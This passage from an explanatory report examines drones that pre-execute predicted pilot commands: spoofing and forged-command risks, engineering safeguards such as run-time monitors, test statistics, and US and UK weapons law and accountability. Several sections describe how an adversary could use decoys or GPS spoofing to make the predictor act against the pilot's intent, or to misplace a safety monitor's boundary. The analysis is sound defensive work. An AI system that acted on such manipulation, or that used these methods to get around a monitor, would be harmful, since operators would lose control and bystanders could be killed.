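On a manually flown drone, a forged command usually stops having an effect soon after a genuine one replaces it, but it can affect a predictor's estimates for longer. If an adversary forged the three slight left inputs in the earlier blending example, the software would double the false turn and keep its mistaken estimate until enough genuine commands outweighed the forged ones.

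Authentication lets the drone reject commands that did not come from its own control station or that were changed on the way. It protects received commands equally well with or without prediction. It cannot restore commands that jamming has blocked, and it does not check forecast commands, which the drone generates itself rather than receiving over the link.

Authentication also leaves the predictor's other inputs exposed. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, reviewed 130 publications on the security of remotely operated walking robots and related machines. He rates authentication as ready for use and strong against attacks on communication, commands and networks, but finds that it gives no protection against attacks on the robot's perception, its estimate of its location or what the operator sees. Defences for those areas are mostly still at the laboratory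 stage. Only 15 of the sources provide direct evidence on walking robots, but the distinction also applies to drones, where authentication can verify a command but cannot detect that the camera is pointed at a decoy.

#### False satellite navigation

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys, Kyle Wesson and colleagues took control of a drone at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Stix's *Could Civilian Drones Become Lethal Projectiles?* describes how easily they did it through an unsecured radio link. The test is widely known as a demonstration of GPS spoofing, in which a receiver accepts false satellite signals and miscalculates its position.

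Iran's capture of a US RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011 is a more famous but disputed case. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had cut the drone's link and then used false GPS signals to make it land in the wrong place. US officials blamed a malfunction. No public evidence settles the question, so the case cannot show how well spoofing works against a military drone. If the Iranian account is true, the attack exploited the drone's fixed response to a lost link and did not require predicting or misleading a pilot.

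Spoofing satellite navigation could mislead shared-control software without misleading a pilot who steers by video. Suppose two buildings stand 30 metres apart, and the software uses satellite navigation to judge which one the pilot is approaching. A false shift of 30 metres could cause the software to pick the wrong one. The pilot would still see the correct building in the video and steer towards it, while the software pulled the drone to the side. The same error would affect any other function that relied on satellite navigation, including return-home on a manual drone.

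#### Testing the comparison directly

An experiment could settle much of this by giving teams of mock adversaries the same number of practice flights against each type of control. Some teams would only watch the drones, while others would also receive a copy of the software. The researchers would measure how often each team stopped the drone and, separately, how often the team made it do something the pilot did not want. Teams might stop a predictive drone less often but misdirect it more often. As in the comparison of control methods proposed earlier, the pilots would need to change plan on some flights.

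## What engineering safeguards limit the harm of a wrong prediction?

Engineers can restrict what a drone may do in response to a predicted command, make the software wait when it is unsure, and add simpler software that can take over. No published flight test appears to have combined these safeguards with software that predicts a drone pilot's commands. The closest flight evidence comes from fighter jets with a pilot on board, so the drone figures below are calculated from assumed speeds and delays.

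### Acting early only on reversible manoeuvres

A drone could pre-execute only those manoeuvres that it can undo before they cause harm. A weapon release is irreversible, so the release mechanism should respond only to a command that the drone has received and authenticated. The safest design gives the predictor no connection to that mechanism.

For other manoeuvres, reversibility depends on speed and distance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A drone approaching people beside a vehicle has a similar point of no return. Before it acts on a forecast that the pilot will continue, it needs enough room to fly until a contrary command could arrive, and then to stop:

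room needed = v × H + v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the drone's speed, H is the prediction horizon and a is the drone's maximum braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a horizon of 0.5 seconds and braking of 10 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 + 20 = 30 metres to stop. At 40 metres per second it needs 100 metres. A fixed list of "reversible" manoeuvres would not account for this difference, so the software has to recalculate the distance as the drone flies.

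Many FPV attack drones carry their explosive into the target, so their final approach is the weapon release. On these drones, the rule would forbid pre-execution during that approach, when jamming is often heaviest and armed forces would most want help.

The rule also relies on the drone having accurate data on where people and obstacles are. Several manoeuvres that are each reversible can together cause lasting harm, for example by using the battery power that the drone needs to get home.

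### Capping the prediction horizon

Capping the prediction horizon limits how far one wrong forecast can take the drone. If the software wrongly accelerates the drone sideways at a rate a for the full horizon H, the drone moves ½ × a × H² off its path before the correction arrives, then the same distance again while it brakes at the same rate. The total deviation is a × H², so halving the horizon cuts it by three-quarters. At 10 metres per second squared, the deviation is 10 metres for a horizon of one second, 2.5 metres for 0.5 seconds and 0.6 metres for 0.25 seconds.

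If the drone reaches the time limit on prediction without receiving a command, it switches to a fixed response such as hovering. An enemy can trigger this response by jamming the link for long enough. With a short limit, prediction cannot compensate for all of the delay on a slow link, and the limit cannot prevent a forecast that is wrong from the start.

If every received command restarts the timer, a drone that receives only one command in ten over a patchy link could still fly mostly on forecasts without ever reaching the cap. A second limit, on the share of recent flight that used forecasts, would prevent this.

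### Waiting when the prediction is uncertain

Designers could let the software act early only when one manoeuvre is clearly the most likely. A statistical method called conformal prediction can set that standard by turning the model's probabilities into a list of plausible manoeuvres with a known error rate.

Engineers first collect recordings that they did not use for training. For each one, they calculate how badly the model was surprised:

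score = 1 − probability the model gave to what the pilot actually did

They then sort the n scores from smallest to largest. For an error rate of α, the cut-off, q, is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 recordings and an error rate of 5%, it is the 95th score. On a new flight, the software lists every manoeuvre with a probability of at least 1 − q. If the new flight resembles the recorded ones, the list includes the pilot's real choice at least 95% of the time. The drone acts early when the list contains one manoeuvre and waits when it contains more.

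Suppose q is 0.8, so the list includes every manoeuvre with a probability of at least 0.2. In the earlier Bayesian example, "continue the approach" starts at 0.9 and "break off" at 0.1. Only "continue" is on the list, so the drone may act on it. After one slight left input, "break off" rises to 0.25 and joins the list, so the drone waits for commands to arrive. Breaking off became the more likely manoeuvre only after three such inputs, but one is enough to stop the drone from acting early.

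The 5% error rate is an average over all manoeuvres. If only 1% of manoeuvres are break-offs, the software could omit every break-off from its lists and still meet the target. Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for break-offs, but they need at least 19 recorded break-offs for an error rate of 5%, and 99 for 1%. The errors may also be concentrated in the cases where the drone acts. If half of all lists hold a single manoeuvre and all the errors fall in that half, 10% of the drone's early actions will be wrong.

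#### What an adversary does to the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new flights come from the same mix of situations as the recordings. An adversary can deliberately break that assumption. Suppose the pilot has made one slight left input and the drone is waiting. A decoy then raises the predicted odds of continuing from 3:1 to 9:1. The probability of breaking off drops back to 0.1, "break off" disappears from the list, and the drone starts acting on its forecast again. The 5% figure does not cover this case if the recordings contain no decoys. Engineers can add flights with decoys to the recordings, but the adversary can build a kind of decoy that those flights don't include.

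An adversary could also keep the system uncertain about the operator's intent, so that the drone always waits for an explicit command. This does less harm than causing a wrong prediction, because the drone then flies like one that doesn't predict intent.

Software can check for a broken guarantee by comparing its lists with the commands that arrive later. If the true error rate is 5%, four or more misses in 20 manoeuvres would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so four misses would be a good reason to switch prediction off. However, the drone would already have made those mistakes, and jamming would block the commands needed to detect them.

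### A simple monitor that can take over

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the commands of a complex controller, and a simpler backup takes over when a command would be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify the monitor and backup without verifying the complex controller to the same standard. Engineers do not have to repeat that work when the complex controller changes, so this approach would suit a predictor that they retrain often.

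One common type of monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position. It accepts the controller's command as long as the backup would keep the aircraft within its limits and end in a safe state, such as a hover clear of obstacles. The monitor switches to the backup before it is too late for the manoeuvre to reach that state safely.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a version on a modified F-16 with a human pilot. Like shared control, the software, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's, but the backup's share depends on danger instead of a guess about intent. That share is 0 in safe flight and rises towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit.

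In all 14 scenarios over five flights, the Guardrails system kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. It enforced these limits whatever the reason for a bad command, so the same approach should also work when the command comes from a wrong prediction.

A drone can misread its pilot without breaking any flight limit, for example by wrongly continuing towards a vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier monitors mainly protect the vehicle they monitor, for example from collisions, and do not check whether a command serves the mission. To catch the drone's error, engineers would have to give the monitor a specific rule, such as a minimum distance the drone must keep from the other vehicle unless it has recently received a command.

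The monitor also depends on accurate sensor data and an accurate model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model, as a drone with a damaged rotor might. If an attacker spoofed the drone's position, the monitor would enforce its boundary in the wrong place.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on its F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and then returns control to the pilot.

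In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) puts a pilot's incapacitation after this kind of blackout at 28 seconds, which is too long for a warning to have saved him.

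#### Waiting until the pilot should have acted

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots will turn off a system that causes accidents or annoys them. During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off.

To decide when the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could avoid the ground. An aware pilot would have acted by then, so the lack of a response is evidence that something is wrong.

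The system also avoids intervening when its information is poor. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides by Skoog from 2009, specifies that it should manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a system of this kind inhibits itself if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or choose smaller safety margins for low flying.

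#### The record of saves

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the figures may come from different times, but experts also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software in all three incidents it discusses, while Lockheed Martin considers only one a definite save.

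Even the lower count is strong evidence that software can safely override a pilot in this situation. Taiwan is testing the system for its F-16Vs after one crashed into the sea in January, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

#### Late intervention compared with early prediction

Auto GCAS also acts on a prediction, but it predicts something easier and acts much later than a drone that pre-executes commands.

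| | Auto GCAS | Pre-execution |
|---|---|---|
| What the software predicts | The aircraft's path | The pilot's next command |
| When it acts | After an aware pilot would have acted | Before the pilot's command arrives |
| What no input from the pilot suggests | The pilot may be unconscious or distracted | The pilot may not have decided yet |
| If the software does nothing | A crash is likely | The drone responds late |
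| If the software is wrong | Usually an unnecessary climb | Possibly a move towards people |

The starting point also affects how many errors are acceptable. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose a way to certify such systems for small civilian aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy. They compare risks with a ratio:

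risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

The numerator includes collisions that the system itself causes. LeClair and colleagues would accept a higher failure rate than usual because the system acts when a crash is already likely, but they add that this reasoning does not generally apply to other automated systems. Pre-execution on a drone usually starts during normal flight, so a wrong forecast can create a danger where there was none.

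The designers of Auto GCAS could also assume that no pilot wants to hit the ground, but the pilot of an attack drone may want to hit a target. A drone could still wait as late as Auto GCAS does before intervening. It could fly towards a vehicle on forecast commands until the last point where it could turn away, about 30 metres out in the earlier example, and then break off unless it received an actual command to continue.

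### Labelling received and forecast commands

Every command should carry a label showing whether the drone received it or forecast it. The control software can then turn the drone more gently when it acts on a forecast, which the driver in the FoReCo robot arm could not do. It can also reject any forecast that reaches the weapon system by mistake.

The flight record needs the same labels. Suppose the pilot turns hard left just as jamming starts, and the command gets through late:

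| Drone's clock | Received command | Forecast command | Command flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 s | Straight | None | Received |
| 10.02 s | None | Straight | Forecast |
| 10.30 s | Hard left, sent at 10.02 s | Straight | Received |

The drone flew straight for 0.28 seconds after the pilot commanded a turn, covering 5.6 metres at 20 metres a second. Without labels, an investigator might conclude that the pilot had turned late.

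*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) offers a precedent for logging in its example requirements for a ground-collision system, which include a record of every event, mode change, fault and pilot override. In shared control, each command mixes the pilot's input with the software's, so the log has to record both inputs and the weight of each instead of a single label per command. Engineers could also use these records to keep the software's own commands out of its training data.

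Labels in the record help explain a wrong manoeuvre afterwards but do not prevent it. An attack drone would also have to send its record back before impact, and jamming could block data from the last seconds, which are the most important.

### A hazard analysis of one unsafe action

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, to find ways a system can cause harm even if every part works as designed. They start with the loss they want to prevent and draw the control loop. They then look for unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if it is needed but missing, causes harm, comes at the wrong time, or stops too soon or lasts too long. For each unsafe action, they trace the causes and write constraints that the design must meet.

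In our example, the loss is the death of people beside the vehicle. The control loop runs from the operator through the control station, radio link, predictor and arbitration rule to the flight controller, and back to the operator through the video. The unsafe action is an approach that lasts too long because the drone continues it after the operator has decided to break off.

| Possible cause | Constraint | Test |
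|---|---|---|
| The predictor still rates "continue" as the likeliest goal | One contrary input stops pre-execution | Pilots break off gently at random moments |
| Jamming blocks the break-off command | The drone turns away at the last safe point unless a recent received command says to continue | Cut the link as the stick moves |
| Arbitration weakens the pilot's turn | A full stick movement gives the pilot full control | Command a hard turn when the software is most confident |
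| A frozen or generated picture makes the pilot think the drone is turning | The screen shows the age of the last real picture | Freeze the video during a break-off |
| The software mistakes a forecast for a received command and restarts its timer | Only authenticated commands restart the timer | Block all received commands and check that the timer runs out |

Better prediction would help with the first three causes but not the last two.

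Some constraints also have military drawbacks. If the drone turns away whenever the link fails near a target, an enemy can protect a vehicle by jamming the area around it. If a full stick movement always gives the pilot full control, the pilot can take full control by accident. The analysis can show these conflicts, but people still have to choose which risk to accept.

### What could a test programme establish?

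Testing should begin with wide safety margins. For Auto GCAS, Skoog planned to simulate every run first, then fly with at least four seconds of reaction time available. The team would reduce that to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, and stop earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. A drone team could reduce the distance to a dummy target in the same way.

The tests would need to cover four conditions that ordinary flights rarely include:

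- **Unseen pilots.** People whose flights were not in the training data fly the drone, including some who are tired or have an unusual style.
- **Rare manoeuvres.** Pilots break off, circle or change targets without warning, often enough to give a separate result for each.
- **Link loss at the worst moment.** Testers replay the same break-off and cut the link at a different time in each run. Steps of 20 ms, from one second before the stick moves to one second after, give 101 runs.
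- **Red teams who know the model.** Mock adversaries receive a copy of the predictor and try to make the drone do something the pilot does not want.

#### The 3/n rule

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

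(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that Auto GCAS testing included 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.18% at 95% confidence. But fly-ups on one flight share the same aircraft, crew and weather. Treating each flight as one trial gives a much weaker limit of 2.9%.

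The same problem affects tests with new pilots. If 30 pilots each break off 20 approaches without a failure, treating the 600 trials as independent gives a limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. But with only 30 pilots tested, the software could still misread up to about 10% of all pilots.

| Approaches without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Flight time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
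| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 3 million | One in a million | 250,000 hours, or about 28 years |

Flight tests could therefore establish a failure rate of about one in 1,000, but not the one in a million that acting early might require when a mistake could kill someone. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix or retrain the predictor, they have to restart its count, though they can keep the results for an unchanged monitor.

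LeClair and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ground-collision systems. They propose that errors should create a collision risk less than once per 100,000 flight hours away from airports. Showing this by flying would take about 300,000 hours without such an error. They think flight or simulator tests alone are unlikely to establish failure rates, and recommend running many randomised computer simulations.

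Simulation reproduces ground collisions better than it reproduces operator intent. Engineers can model terrain and aircraft physics fairly well, but testing a predictor also requires simulated pilots who change their minds as real ones do. Three million simulated approaches without an error would establish the predictor's failure rate only for those simulated pilots.

The 3/n rule does not apply to the link-loss runs or the red teams, because both test the hardest cases instead of a sample of typical flights. Even if a red team fails 300 times, the next adversary may succeed more than 1% of the time by trying something new. It is more useful to record how much the team knew, how long it tried and which attacks worked. After engineers fix a weakness, a new team should attack the revised software, because the defences in the Go experiments failed against new opponents.

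## What do the rules for armed systems require, and who answers for a wrong prediction?

A military's weapons policy and the law of war determine whether it has to run tests like these. They also affect who answers for a death if the software still misreads a pilot. The main US policy on autonomous weapons does not mention software that predicts its operator, so applying it to such a drone requires interpretation.

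### Which US directive is in force?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026, but a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon had 90 days to issue the update, which puts the deadline at 3 September.

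No report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But the Pentagon does not always announce such changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without telling the public. The revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. The doctrine covers targeting rather than flying, but pre-execution would fit the quoted description. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

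In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis for the update and warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents.

Congress may also write parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would require a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records might omit a wrongly predicted turn, because a turn does not select a target. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and such an error would belong there. On 17 November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) still described the legislation as a bill.

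### What the directive requires

Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to control every movement. Several more specific requirements would be difficult for a predictive drone to meet:

| Subject | Requirement | Difficulty for a predictive drone |
|---|---|---|
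| Attacks | Keep to a time and area consistent with commander and operator intentions, or stop or get more operator input | The software may have the operator's intention wrong without detecting it |
| Interface | Show which actions the system will perform, give feedback on its status, and let operators switch functions on and off | When pre-execution works, the software's movement looks like the pilot's own |
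| Testing | Test realistically against adversaries who adapt, and test again after changes | Each retraining may change how the software reads a break-off |
| Interference | Make AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing | A decoy can mislead the software without fooling the pilot |

The directive's main aim is to reduce unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The wording leaves unclear whose intention counts when the commander and the operator want different things. If our drone hits the vehicle after the pilot has decided to break off, the commander may still have wanted the vehicle destroyed.

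The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines. Designers therefore must address wrong predictions even when the enemy causes them. But they only have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no number. Two programmes could claim to comply while accepting very different error rates for break-offs.

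### Does a predictive drone fall under it?

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though software may track them, time the shot or guide the weapon. The requirements above apply to both. Except for a few defensive and non-lethal uses, autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

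The table applies these definitions to different drones. The classifications are interpretations of the text, not official rulings.

| Drone | Likely status | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout with a predictor | Outside the directive | No |
| Reusable armed drone that predicts turns, while a person selects the target and releases the weapon | Semi-autonomous | No |
| One-way attack drone that a pilot steers throughout | Probably outside, as a manually guided munition | No |
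| One-way attack drone that flies on forecasts towards a target the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| One-way attack drone that infers which target the pilot means and hits it | Arguably autonomous | Yes |

The directive's stated purpose covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions on remotely operated armed platforms. On the reusable drone, a predicted turn can also change where the weapon is pointing when the pilot fires. Both points weaken a developer's possible argument that predicting turns is no more a weapon function than an autopilot is.

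The one-way drone is harder to classify because its final manoeuvre is the attack. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser- and wire-guided weapons as examples. DefenseScoop (2023) paraphrased this as munitions "remotely guided by an operator", which fits an ordinary FPV attack drone. A predictor weakens the case for excluding the drone, because the pilot is not guiding it while it acts on a forecast.

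The directive allows software in a semi-autonomous system to help guide the weapon to a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. But it defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, so software that works out which of two adjacent vehicles the pilot means is arguably selecting the target. The simulated landing assistant that put nearly one drone in five on the wrong platform was making this kind of choice.

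A developer could reply that the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the system is *intended* to do, and that the designers intended the drone to hit only the vehicle the pilot wanted. A wrong guess would then be a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon. The wording permits this reading, but the drone would then not need senior approval, no matter how often it chose the wrong vehicle. Just Security argues that the definitions need tightening, in part because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

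The break-off is a different problem because the pilot did select the vehicle and then changed their mind. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall them after launch, so classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous does not guarantee that the pilot can cancel an attack. The requirement to keep attacks consistent with the operator's intentions offers more protection. A drone that turned away unless it received a new command to continue would fit that requirement well.

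Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for allowing officials to waive senior approval "in cases of urgent military need". It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Congress has since passed *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice when officials grant waivers.

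### British policy and weapons reviews

JSP 936, the United Kingdom's policy on dependable AI in defence, uses the standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A related British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. A pilot who can see a wrong turn and cancel it about a second later arguably has oversight, but it is less clear that the pilot controlled a turn that began before they moved the stick. JSP 936 covers AI in defence generally, so it could plausibly apply to a flight predictor that never selects a target.

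Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

On a one-way attack drone, the predictor helps guide the weapon, so it would be hard to leave out of a review. On a reusable drone, reviewers might treat it as ordinary flight software and never ask how often it misreads a pilot. If they did ask, they would need to know how often it errs when a pilot breaks off near people. They would also have to decide when retraining has changed the software enough to need another review.

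Reviewers may have little time for this. A US memo of September 2026 set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The ten days start once reviewers have the information they need. The target does not cover attack drones, but it could cover an interceptor drone that predicts its pilot's commands. Ten days may be enough to assess existing test results, but probably not to commission new flights with unannounced break-offs.

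### The treaty talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its Review Conference was due in November 2026. The outcome has yet to be confirmed, so the talks can't yet be judged a success or a failure.

It is also unconfirmed whether any draft text covers systems that anticipate a human order. That would depend largely on the definition: a treaty limited to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention would miss a drone that uses forecasts of its pilot's commands to fly towards a target the pilot chose, while a treaty that required human control throughout an attack could cover it. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour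 people cannot predict or whose effects they cannot control, and limits on all others.

The convention also offers a precedent for a narrower rule. In a 2025 analysis of military brain-computer interfaces on the ICRC's blog, Gielas notes that a 1995 protocol banned only lasers designed to blind people. She suggests that states could similarly prohibit brain interfaces from directly controlling weapons. An equivalent rule for operator prediction would turn the earlier safeguard into law by barring predicted commands from releasing a weapon or flying a one-way attack drone's final approach.

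The United States and China reached a separate understanding on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no significant military operation should go ahead on an AI decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the US government has not explained whether a person must approve each strike or only the whole operation. Either rule could fail to protect the people beside our vehicle, because a person may have approved the strike before the pilot decided to break off.

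### Who is responsible when the software misreads the pilot?

Suppose the pilot decides to break off an approach, but the drone speeds up because its software predicted that the pilot would continue, and the people beside the vehicle die. The pilot did not order that movement. The developer built software that usually predicts that approaches will continue, but did not choose what it did on this flight. The commander accepted the system and ordered the mission without knowing that the software would mispredict this pilot's intent. All three contributed to the deaths, but none of them chose the movement that caused them.

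Gielas describes a similar problem with neural decoders, which translate brain signals into commands. In one of her examples, an interface detects a soldier's intent to manoeuvre before the soldier moves, and an automatic system starts evasive action. If such a system kills someone, investigators may struggle to tell whether the user intended to kill, the device malfunctioned or the decoder misinterpreted the signals. The interface might also respond to brain activity the soldier is unaware of. Similarly, a drone that tracked its pilot's gaze could turn because of a glance the pilot does not remember.

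Software that uses only stick commands leaves better evidence, because if the commands are labelled, investigators could see what the pilot sent and what the drone followed. But if the drone moves before the pilot does, there is no command yet to compare with the forecast. A pilot who then goes along with the movement will send a matching command, and the log will look as though the pilot had wanted it from the start. The pilot's memory may not show whether the pilot intended the movement either, since people can feel they caused movements a computer helped to make.

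Gielas suggests that monitoring soldiers' brains for stress and mental workload could help show whether an action was deliberate, though she warns that it would intrude on their privacy. Such a record might show that our pilot was overloaded, but probably not which way the pilot meant to turn.

#### The case for existing law

A defender of existing law could reply that people can be responsible for using a weapon without choosing its every movement. If a missile's guidance fails, nobody has chosen its path, but people still answer for how they tested it and where they fired it. Directive 3000.09 already requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive's ethical principles also keep personnel responsible for the development and use of AI.

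This argument is strongest when the error was foreseeable. Suppose pilots break off one approach in 100, and tests show that the software misreads one break-off in ten. Over 1,000 approaches, a commander should expect one misread break-off on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The commander can know that an error will probably happen, even without knowing on which flight, and so could be held responsible for sending that drone towards vehicles with civilians nearby.

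Responsibility would depend on what each person knew. If the developer hid the test result, much of the blame would shift to the developer. The pilot would bear some of the blame if they ignored a clear warning and had time to override. A claim against the supplier for a defective product would depend on national law, and the supplier would probably reply that the military had set the specification and accepted the tests.

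The strict legal doctrine of command responsibility fits this case less well, because it makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A software error is not a subordinate's crime, so a case against our commander would have to rest on the commander's own decision to use the drone. The state can also owe compensation for a violation of the law of war even if no court finds an individual guilty.

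A rare error could kill someone even though everyone took reasonable care. Existing law may treat this as an accident, as it might with a failed missile. People who think an identifiable person must be responsible for each killing will see a gap in responsibility that better records cannot close. Those who accept accidents with other weapons will probably accept this one, provided the system was tested honestly and its error rate was low.

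Foreseeability also depends on someone measuring errors after the drone enters service. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But if nobody counts how often a predictor misreads its pilots, it will be hard to prove that a commander should have foreseen an error.
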